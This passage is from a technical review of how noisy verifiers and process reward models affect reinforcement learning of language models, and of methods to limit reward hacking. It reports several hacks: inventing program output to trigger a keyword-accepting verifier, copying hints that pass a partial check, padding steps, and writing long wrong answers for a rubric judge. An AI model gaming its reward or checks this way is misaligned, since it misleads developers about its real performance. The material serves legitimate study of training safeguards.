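$$\hat r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\hat r_j=\frac{\tilde r_i-\bar r_{-i}}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

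The error rates now change only the size of the update. In the example, the correction makes each update 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as large. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the method as effectively a change in learning rate. This is consistent with the threshold, because random errors with a positive $Y$ shrink the average update without changing its direction.

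### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' second method, the *forward correction*, needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by

$$w=\rho_1\ \text{ if accepted},\qquad w=\rho_1-1\ \text{ if rejected}$$

At $\rho_1=0.2$, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight for a right answer is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$. For a wrong answer, it is $-(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$, which is −0.7 if $\rho_0=0.1$. On average, training directly lowers the probability of only wrong answers, and the probability they lose goes to right answers.

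The weight is the observed reward minus a constant baseline, $1-\rho_1$, so the average direction of the update is the same for any estimate of $\rho_1$. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the constant still matters with small groups and clipping. For example, if the verifier rejects every response in a group, GRPO makes no update, whereas the forward correction lowers the probability of all of them.

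Accuracy barely changed when the method was deliberately given values of $\rho_1$ between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. The method is therefore robust to a bad estimate, but the result also suggests that its benefits do not depend much on knowing the error rate.

They also tested the method with a real rule-based checker. They estimated the checker's false-negative rate by sending a random sample of rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model verifier. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

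| Model | Before training (per cent) | Rule-based checker | Language model judge | Checker + appeals to TinyV | Appeals + forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

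The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker on all four models. Without the correction, letting TinyV overturn rejections lowered accuracy on three of them, possibly because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers. A run with the plain checker and an arbitrary constant in place of $1-\rho_1$ would show whether the estimated rate contributed anything.

In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5 per cent for some answer formats and 45 per cent for others, and the false-positive rate was 20 per cent for all of them. Uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent. Under Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy should have improved even without a correction, because $Y$ was at least 0.35. The corrected runs also omitted GRPO's division by the standard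 deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error rates.

Results for Qwen2.5-Math need particular care. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Llama models gained little or got worse.

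Cai and colleagues suggest applying both corrections to binary step scores too. This would not prevent the reward hacking in the four-response example, because the backward correction at best recovers the true step labels on average, and C has the highest sum of those labels.

### Wrong answer keys

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction does not help, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers are wrong in the same way as the policy's own mistakes. Without a correction, such answers lowered accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10 per cent of the data, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

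A likely reason is that the average error rate doesn't match the error rate on any single prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten has a wrong reference answer. On that prompt, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong answer that the policy often gives, so $Y$ is negative. On the other nine, $Y$ is 1. Multiplying every update by the same positive number doesn't change the direction of any update, so the bad prompt still pushes the policy the wrong way. In the study that tested this, only rechecking the labels worked.

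### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues call an error *systematic* if it depends on features of the prompt or response, such as the format or a keyword. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, using a variant of GRPO and a deliberately flawed verifier.

Systematic false negatives and random errors mainly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually performed about as well as one trained with a perfect verifier.

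False positives were much more damaging. When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose almost to 1 by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so training stalled.

In two other runs, the verifier accepted any response containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a perfect verifier. The first policy could write "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic as before, but the second learned to include "python" by writing a short program and inventing its output. For $332.419-993.538+740.756$, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

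A low error rate before training doesn't rule out this kind of collapse. If responses rarely contain "python" at first, the false-positive rate is close to zero and $Y$ is close to 1. But a policy that solves 40 per cent of problems gets an average reward of 0.4, and one that always includes the word gets 1. Training therefore makes the word more common, and $Y$ falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues' threshold gives the direction of learning only for the current error rates, and it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

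Gupta and Joshi found no test of either noise correction against false positives that a policy can exploit. The corrections still reward every accepted response more than every rejected one, so they are unlikely to remove the incentive to exploit these false positives.

Systematic errors are not always exploitable, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy did not exploit a keyword that triggered acceptance only half the time.

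### Detecting accepted errors with audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a task in which the policy replaces six digits according to a table and gives a 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt includes a hint whose last two digits are correct but whose other ten contain an error, so copying the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

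In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B was first trained on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the verifier rejects, then trained with 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The pattern was the same for all five training seeds.

The verifier never rejected a correct answer in this task, but before GRPO it accepted about 56 per cent of wrong ones. $Y$ was therefore about 0.44, well above the threshold, yet the share of correct answers still fell. The share of rejected answers fell even further, from 30.5 to 0.6 per cent, so accepted wrong answers made up a larger share of the total.

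Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let $q$ now be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group of responses, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the log-probability that the policy writes a response from that group, with subscripts $H$ for accepted errors, $G$ for correct responses and $N$ for rejected ones. In their idealised model of training, $q$ grows exactly when

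$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. The second is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors can help reinforce themselves. In a smaller simulation, correctness kept rising when accepted errors initially made up 10 per cent of accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30 per cent, and fell throughout at 50 per cent.

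They also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone. Suppose one developer wants all 12 digits to be right and another cares only about the last two. With the same verifier, both would see the same rewards and updates, although the first policy is failing and the second is succeeding. More verdicts from that verifier would not help. A developer needs separate information about which accepted answers are correct.

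Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses to find errors that the final-answer check had missed. Their *raw* correction estimates the direction in which accepted errors become more likely and moves the policy the opposite way, which amounts to lowering the reward for those errors. The *projected* correction first removes any part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If they audit only a quarter of accepted responses, they count each error found four times to compensate.

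| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct (per cent) | Accepted but wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | none | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO + raw correction | all | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO + projected correction | all | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO + raw correction | one quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| GRPO + projected correction | one quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses kept nearly all the benefit and took only 72 audits per run on average. The projected correction raised accuracy faster, reaching 85.0 per cent after five rounds compared with 65.6 per cent for the raw correction, but it had no advantage by the end.

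Auditing was unusually easy in this task because a program could check every answer exactly. In practice, an auditor may miss the same errors as the verifier. Moya and colleagues' theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer. In addition, the model had learned to copy hints before reinforcement learning began.

When a developer can repair only some of a verifier's errors, it matters which ones they repair. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of verifier errors constant. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, these answers fell from about 12.8 per cent of accepted responses before training to 2.5 per cent after it. When all 64 problems shared one, the average after training was 16.0 per cent, although a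 single collapsed run accounts for much of that figure. Rewarding the shared answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on the others, because all the problems train the same parameters.

Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives to many prompts.

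### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A verifier can judge every final answer correctly and still reward solutions with bad reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards. The most common fault (34 cases) was using an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In 22 cases, a faulty method happened to give the right number, much as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4. Another 21 contained "Miracle Steps", where the correct result appears without a valid derivation.

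The model may make some of these jumps because it has memorized the answer. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without showing its reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63 per cent of those whose solutions had other faults.

Whether it is a verifier error to accept a correct final answer with invalid reasoning depends on the task. If only the final answer matters, the outcome reward is right. If a user needs a valid argument, the verifier has accepted a bad response, and a good step scorer provides information that the outcome reward lacks.

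Corrections that preserve the best policy under the outcome reward cannot use the step scores to rank sound solutions above flawed ones that reach the right answer. Suppose a fifth response, E, contains three bad steps and then states the right answer, and its step scores sum to −3. GRM gives A and E the same return of 1. ADOPS adds 6 points to E, which ties it with A at 4, and would add more if E's reasoning were worse. Ranking E below A would make E a false negative.

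Mang and colleagues instead trained the model on scores from another language model, which judged each solution against a rubric written for that problem. They measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem had both a right answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, this rose from 26.7 per cent with outcome rewards to 62.6 per cent with rubric rewards, and Miracle Steps became 71 per cent less common. They argue that ordinary PRMs can be too generic to detect these faults, so the problem-specific rubrics may be important. But a rubric is not a complete safeguard, because Tan and colleagues' policy learned to exploit a rubric judge when the judge's score was the only reward.

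A developer could use step scores to rank only the responses that the verifier accepts, while keeping all of them above the rejected ones. In the digit-replacement task, a scorer that detected the errors in the copied hints could then do some of an auditor's work. But the policy would still be training against that scorer, so it might learn to write false reasoning that earns good step scores.

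## Other ways to limit reward hacking

GRM and ADOPS always use the step scores but change how they add up. Developers can instead restrict when the scores count, replace the learned scorer with rules, constrain the policy, or train on the outcome reward alone. The table compares these approaches, and its last column shows whether the policies that are best under the outcome reward stay best under each approach.

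| Approach | Relies on | Blocks | Main cost | Keeps the best policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use step scores only when every answer is wrong | A PRM that works on hard prompts | Step scores outweighing a right answer in the same group | PRM scoring | Not proved |
| Reward only steps before the first error | A PRM that can find the first error | Credit for steps after a mistake | PRM scoring | Yes |
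| Grade reasoning only among right answers | A fair judge | Wrong answers earning a good grade | Judge calls | No |
| Fade the step scores out | Useful guidance early on | Hacks that need continued step rewards | Judge calls until the fade ends | Yes, but training may not reach them |
| Check steps by rule | A task with fixed rules | Winning over a learned scorer | Writing rules and labels | No, but the best responses are still right |
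| Stay near the starting policy | A reward that is sound for that policy | Large shifts in behaviour | Slower or smaller gains | No |
| Penalise detected hacks | A detector that stays accurate | Hacks it recognises | Detection or audits | Only if false alarms are rare or evenly spread |
| Drop step scores | Some right answers to learn from | All hacks of the step scorer | None | Yes |

### Step scores as a fallback

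*VeriGate* uses the PRM's step scores only when all the answers in a group are wrong, since they all get the same outcome reward. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO on the outcome reward. If all the answers are right, there is no update.

Each step's credit is then based on its reward-to-go in step scores, $c_{i,j}$ for step $j$ of response $i$. Subtracting the mean of these values over all steps in the group, and dividing by their standard deviation, gives the advantage:

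$$A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

In the four-response example, A and B are correct, so C cannot outrank either one and the step scores have no effect. If the group contained only C and D, C's first step would get +1.64 and D's would get −1.40, so the policy would learn from C's good opening. But C's fifth and sixth steps, which are also sound, would get −0.10 and −0.53 because few good scores come after them.

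The PRM loses influence on a prompt as the policy improves. If each response is right with probability $p$, all eight in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 66 per cent at $p=0.05$, 17 per cent at $p=0.2$ and 0.4 per cent at $p=0.5$. The fallback would still apply often, because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of its MATH training prompts before training and on 39.9 per cent after one pass of ordinary GRPO.

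The table gives this model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published results. The "product" reward multiplies a response's step scores together.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Outcome reward, Dr. GRPO (a revised version of GRPO) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, every group | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
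| *VeriGate*'s step credits, every group | 21.7 |
| *VeriGate*'s step credits, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8 |

The gate matters more than the method of crediting steps. It raised the accuracy of the product reward by almost 17 points, and the more elaborate step credits added only about 1 more. The full method beats GRPO by 3.0 points, of which 2.1 come from a single benchmark, AMC. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it leads by 1.6 points. The paper's headline gains of about 20 and 12 per cent are averages of relative gains, which weight low-scoring benchmarks heavily.

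*VeriGate* also proves that the advantages do not change if a policy finds a style that raises or rescales every $c_{i,j}$ for a prompt in the same way. This protection is narrow, and GRPO's normalisation already provides it when each response has a single score. It does not cover a style that adds the same amount to every *step score*, because this raises $c_{i,j}$ more for early steps than for late ones. It also does not cover padding, because extra steps with positive scores raise $c_{i,j}$ for all the steps before them.

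The gate also opens on the prompts where the PRM is least reliable. The PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder datasets, where many correct solutions scored low. If the policy never solves a prompt, nothing in the reward favours a right answer, so an exploit could persist on that prompt indefinitely.

One experiment trained policies on prompts that GRPO had failed to solve. The policy trained on the product reward scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training but only 0.03 with a different one. The *VeriGate* policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it fitted the quirks of its PRM less closely. But both policies got fewer than 2 per cent of the answers right.

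### Credit up to the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the PRM only to find the first bad step in a wrong response, which they take to be the first step that scores below 0.8. They chose this threshold using ProcessBench, the benchmark of marked first errors described earlier. The steps before the error form the *good prefix*.

Every token then gets a raw credit:

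$$c_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and the token is in the rewarded prefix}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=0.5$. To get the advantage, they average the credits within each response, average those figures over the group, and subtract the result from each token's credit. The table applies this to the four-response example, assuming that all steps have the same length and that the whole good prefix earns credit.

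| Responses in the group | A and B | C, steps 1–6 | C, step 7 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | +0.39 | −0.11 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| C and D only | – | +0.29 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

C's final mistake always gets a larger penalty than its sound steps, but the sound steps can still get a small penalty when other responses succeed. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues set such penalties to zero.

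This reward preserves the best policies if the verifier is accurate, even if the PRM is not. Every correct response returns 1 and every wrong one returns at most 0.5, so the test finds no false positives or false negatives. The same holds from any point in a response, because a correct continuation always has a reward-to-go of 1 and a wrong one at most 0.5. ADOPS needs an estimate of the best correct total to get this result, but this reward needs only a fixed number.

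As with ADOPS, the guarantee covers only the best policies. For example, a policy that always fails after a sound start has a higher average return (0.5) than a policy that is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise fails at the first step.

The policy also learned to split a large step containing a mistake into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the first bad step. This exploit doesn't show up in the return, because a wrong response returns 0.5 however long its good prefix is. It works because training credits every token in that prefix. Liu and colleagues reduced it by withholding credit from a stretch at the end of the prefix that is as long as the prompt. This length worked best in their tests, but they don't expect it to be the best choice everywhere.

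They compared their method with two other uses of step-level information. One adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward, and the other gives a wrong response a single reward based on its share of correct steps. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Outcome reward (per cent) | Outcome + average step score | Share of correct steps | Credit for the good prefix |
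|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The gains over the outcome reward are 1.4 to 1.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one small competition set accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Adding the average score consistently hurt performance, even though an average cannot grow with the number of steps, so removing the incentive to pad was not enough to make the scores useful. Scoring with the PRM made each training step take about 1.1 times as long.

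Liu and colleagues also found that wrong responses often begin with useful correct steps. Of 3,000 wrong responses sampled during training, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error. On 8 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own good prefixes. This comparison favours the prefixes, because the model got 32 more attempts from each one.

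### Grading only the right answers

Tan and colleagues had seen a policy exploit their rubric judge by writing long wrong answers. In *PAPO*, they therefore compare the judge's scores only among responses with right answers. The advantage has two parts:

$$A_i=\frac{o_i-\mu_o}{\sigma_o}+\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here $o_i$ is the outcome reward and $q_i$ is the judge's score. The first mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, while $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ cover only the correct responses. The second term is zero for wrong answers, and for all responses if fewer than two are correct.

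If the judge gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5, the advantages are +2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C and D. Wrong answers cannot gain from the judge, but the correct answer B gets no reinforcement. In a group where every answer is right, the less rigorous ones become less likely. The method therefore does not preserve the set of best policies. Tan and colleagues intend this because they want training to favor sound reasoning over lucky guesses.

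A correct response cannot get a lower total than a wrong one in groups of eight, the size used in the paper, but it can in larger groups. Suppose eight of sixteen responses are right, and the judge gives seven of them the same score and the eighth a lower one. The eighth gets +1 for its answer and −2.65 for its reasoning, a total of −1.65, while the wrong responses get only −1. A developer using larger groups would need to limit the reasoning term or give it a smaller weight.

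The results are among the strongest for any method in this section, partly because Tan and colleagues used three seeds for each setting. Average accuracy on mathematics was 2.1 to 4.9 points higher than with the outcome reward in all five model configurations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the peak on OlympiadBench rose from 46.3 to 51.3 per cent, and a larger judge with a finer rubric raised it to 54.7. Random judge scores gave worse results than the outcome reward alone, so the gain does not come merely from giving correct responses different scores.

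Two simpler ways of combining the judge's score with the outcome reward did less well than *PAPO* on OlympiadBench. Comparing judge scores across the whole group, with wrong answers scored zero, reached 49.6 per cent, and multiplying the judge's score by the outcome reward reached 46.7 per cent. When every answer in a group is right, the outcome reward is always 1, so multiplication gives exactly the same advantages as *PAPO*. The difference between these two methods must therefore start in mixed groups, although Tan and colleagues partly attribute multiplication's lower result to all-correct groups with similar judge scores. For example, if four of eight answers are right, and the judge gives one of those four 0.5 and the other three 1, the advantages of the better and worse right answers differ by 1.08 under multiplication and 2.31 under *PAPO*.

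The judge also has more information than the outcome reward, because it is given a reference solution. The policy still trains against the judge whenever the policy's answer is correct. Its responses grew to about 4,600 tokens, though accuracy rose along with length and the run showed no collapse.

### Fading the step scores out

Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight of their turn scores to zero after the trailer-editing agent had learned to keep gathering evidence without finishing. The weight was 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there for the last 20 updates.

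| | Outcome reward only | Turn scores, fixed weight | Turn scores, fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Content Selection | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Score, Rough Cut | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Score, Fine Cut | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Score, all tasks | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per task | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit (per cent) | 0.3 | 44.1 | 6.2 |

On the three shorter kinds of task, including Narrative Sequencing, the fading weight averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. On Fine Cut, the longest kind, the fading weight improved on the untrained agent by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone. Step-level guidance seems to help most when a session mixes many good and bad turns. In the untrained agent's Fine Cut sessions, the judge rated 16.7 per cent of turns positive and 35.8 per cent negative, whereas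 positive turns far outnumbered negative ones on every other kind of task.

PIES, the exploration method mentioned earlier, relies on the same idea. Once the weight reaches zero, the reward is the outcome reward, so the best policies are the original ones. Before that, a simple bound limits the damage. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the best policy when the step scores have weight $\lambda$, and let $\pi^*$ be a best policy under the outcome reward. Since $\pi_\lambda$ has at least as high a combined return as $\pi^*$,

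$$J_o(\pi^*)-J_o(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ \lambda\,\big(J_F(\pi_\lambda)-J_F(\pi^*)\big)$$

where $J_o$ is the average outcome reward and $J_F$ the average total of step scores. The loss shrinks to zero with $\lambda$ if the step scores have a limited range. If a policy can gain 140 points by padding, however, a weight of 0.01 still allows a loss of up to 1.4, more than the whole outcome reward.

The proof covers the best policy, which training may not reach. If a policy learned never to finish, every attempt would get the same outcome reward, and later updates would give it nothing to learn from. The fade must therefore start before the policy reaches that point. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after watching the fixed-weight run decline, and another task would need its own schedule. Even with this schedule, the agent hit a limit about twenty times as often as after outcome-only training,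 so some of the habit remained. The team trained each version only once.

Fading reduces the PRM's influence on all prompts at once, whereas the gate in *VeriGate* reduces it prompt by prompt. The gate needs no schedule, but it never fully removes the PRM's influence on prompts that the policy keeps failing.

### Checking steps by rule

If a program checks each step, the policy has no learned scorer to exploit. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials. Published guidelines set a fixed series of questions, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments. A decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

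The policy earns reward at each step for choosing the right question and giving the right answer, and more for the right final rating. The table shows results on CochraneForest, the main test set. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three ratings, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one.

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 31.6 |
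| Outcome reward | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| Outcome reward + language model judge of steps | 78.2 | 56.1 |
| Outcome reward + medical PRM | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| Outcome reward + rule-checked steps | 87.9 | 76.7 |
| Rule-checked steps only | 40.2 | 35.3 |

Checking steps with rules raised F1 by 6.5 points over the outcome reward, while both learned scorers made the result worse. Pronesti and colleagues write that the learned scorers improved substantially on outcome-only training, but their own figures contradict this. On two other test sets, the rules added only 0.5 and 2.1 points.

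Removing the outcome reward lowered F1 by more than 40 points, so even checked steps could not replace it. The steps also did not fully determine the trained model's conclusions. On about 13 per cent of CochraneForest cases, the model gave the right rating even though its own answers implied a different one.

The rules are only as reliable as the reference answers for the steps, which were written by a language model, Llama 3.1 405B. A program therefore compares the policy's answer with another model's judgement. This is harder to exploit than a scorer that responds to style, because the reference does not change with the policy's wording, but the policy can still learn the reference model's systematic mistakes.

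A response earns the highest possible reward only if every step and the final rating are right. Below that maximum, a response with a wrong rating can earn more than one with a right rating. For example, if each of four steps and the final rating were worth 1 point, a response with four right steps and a wrong rating would earn 4 points, while one with two right steps and a right rating would earn 3.

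Pronesti and colleagues prove that correct responses have a positive average advantage if their average reward is higher than that of wrong ones. The raw sum of step scores in the four-response example also meets that condition. Correct responses there average 3 and wrong ones 1.5, which gives average advantages of +0.28 and −0.28. Yet C, which is wrong, has the largest advantage, so the theorem does not rule out reward hacking.

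Few tasks have suitable rules. Formal proofs do, and other assessments with fixed questions and a published decision procedure may too. Pronesti and colleagues tested only risk-of-bias assessment and don't settle whether the method would work for open-ended reasoning.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A developer can also leave a flawed reward in place and limit how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which defined hacking in terms of a reference policy, gives a reason to expect this to work. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have correlation $r$ on the reference policy's responses. Let $g_{\text{proxy}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's average gains over the reference, each in standard deviations of that reward. Then

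$$g_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(g_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\Big),\qquad D=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

where $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. To prove this, split the standardised proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise its average remainder only by moving away from the reference, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. Whatever proxy gain is left over must come from the true reward.

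The four-response example shows the effect. Suppose the reference policy writes each response a quarter of the time, so it is right 50 per cent of the time. The raw return has a correlation of only 0.28 with correctness. Now make each response more or less likely in proportion to its standardised return, which is how the best policy responds to a fairly strong chi-squared penalty:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average return | Right answers (per cent) |
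|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 50 |
| Small move, $D=0.25$ | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 3.59 | 57 |
| Always C, $D=3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A small move raises accuracy because D becomes even rarer, although C becomes more common. Moving all the way to the highest return reduces accuracy to zero.

Most language model training instead limits drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty described at the start. *Correlated Proxies* reports that a chi-squared penalty limited hacking better than a KL penalty in four settings, including training on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty, but their policy still padded its output when trained on raw step scores. Tan and colleagues set their KL penalty to zero, so the collapse they saw when training on the judge's reward alone does not show whether a penalty would have helped.

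Drift is also a useful warning sign. In one experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a heavily weighted step reward cut accuracy from 25 to 12 per cent. Responses were within 1 per cent of the length of those in lightly weighted runs, so a check for padding would have missed the problem. But the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large.

A penalty on distance from the starting policy discourages real improvements as well as exploits. If the starting policy rarely solves a problem, learning to solve it also requires a large change. The penalty can reduce the damage from a bad reward, but it does not restore the original best policies.

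### Penalising detected hacks

A more targeted option is to subtract reward from responses that a detector flags. Suppose the detector flags a share $d$ of hacked responses and a share $f$ of honest ones, and a hacked response earns $h$ more than an honest one. A penalty $\lambda$ makes the hack unprofitable on average if

$$\lambda\,(d-f)>h$$

In the four-response example, C earns 1 point more than A. With $d=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a penalty of 1.2 is enough to make A score higher on average. But if the policy finds a version of the exploit that the detector flags only 10 per cent of the time, the penalty must exceed 20, and honest responses lose at least 1 point on average. False alarms also break ties between correct responses if the detector flags some styles more often than others.

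How well this works therefore depends on whether the detector still catches hacks as the policy changes. Moya and colleagues' audits did, because a program could check all 12 digits of an answer exactly. But when Cheng and colleagues withheld reward from repetitive responses, the policy switched to near-synonyms. Surface features are also a weak basis for a detector. In *VeriGate*, wrong responses with high PRM scores were generally longer than those with low scores, but a hard problem can also need a long solution.

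### Training without step scores

Dropping the step scores removes every exploit of the step scorer and preserves the best policies with no extra compute, but it also removes the guidance the scores provide. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* uses 1,668 training runs on six small models to measure whether that guidance is worth the compute it requires.

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems. As in *Math-Shepherd*, the step reward was based on sampled continuations. The test sampled four from each of five fixed points in a response, and each segment's credit was the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer over that segment. These continuations made up 91 per cent of all generated tokens. With the same budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only GRPO completed 584 updates, while training with the step reward completed 50.

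The table gives the step reward's accuracy relative to outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Same number of tokens | Same training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because software can generate many continuations in parallel, and training does not compute updates from them. After the same number of updates, which is the usual basis for comparison, the step reward with four continuations was 1.5 points ahead.

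The study found a way to deal with groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong that takes less compute. A small predictor estimated the policy's chance of success on 24 candidate prompts, and training used the six with estimates closest to one half plus two chosen at random. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 for Qwen3-0.6B at equal tokens. The benefit is modest, since doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of these results. Selecting prompts also doesn't help with those the policy never solves, which are the ones where step scores can help most.

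The policy can exploit the verifier even without step scores. The study's default check accepted the last number in a response if the required answer box was missing, and some policies gradually stopped using the box. A stricter check prevented this without reducing accuracy.

These results apply only partly to learned PRMs, which need no continuations during reinforcement learning. In the study, each update with four continuations took nearly four times as long as an outcome-only update, whereas Liu and colleagues' PRM made updates only about a tenth longer. Training a PRM can require many continuations or human labels, but developers can train it once and reuse it in many runs.

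The scores also contain different information. In the study, the policy wrote its own continuations. Setlur and colleagues showed that measuring progress with the policy itself gives the same expected update as the outcome reward, so the main possible gain is less noise. A PRM trained on human labels or a stronger model's judgements can add information that the policy lacks, but also errors that the policy can exploit. Published comparisons of learned PRMs mostly count updates or report final accuracy, so they do not show whether using the same computing time for more outcome-only training would have worked as well.
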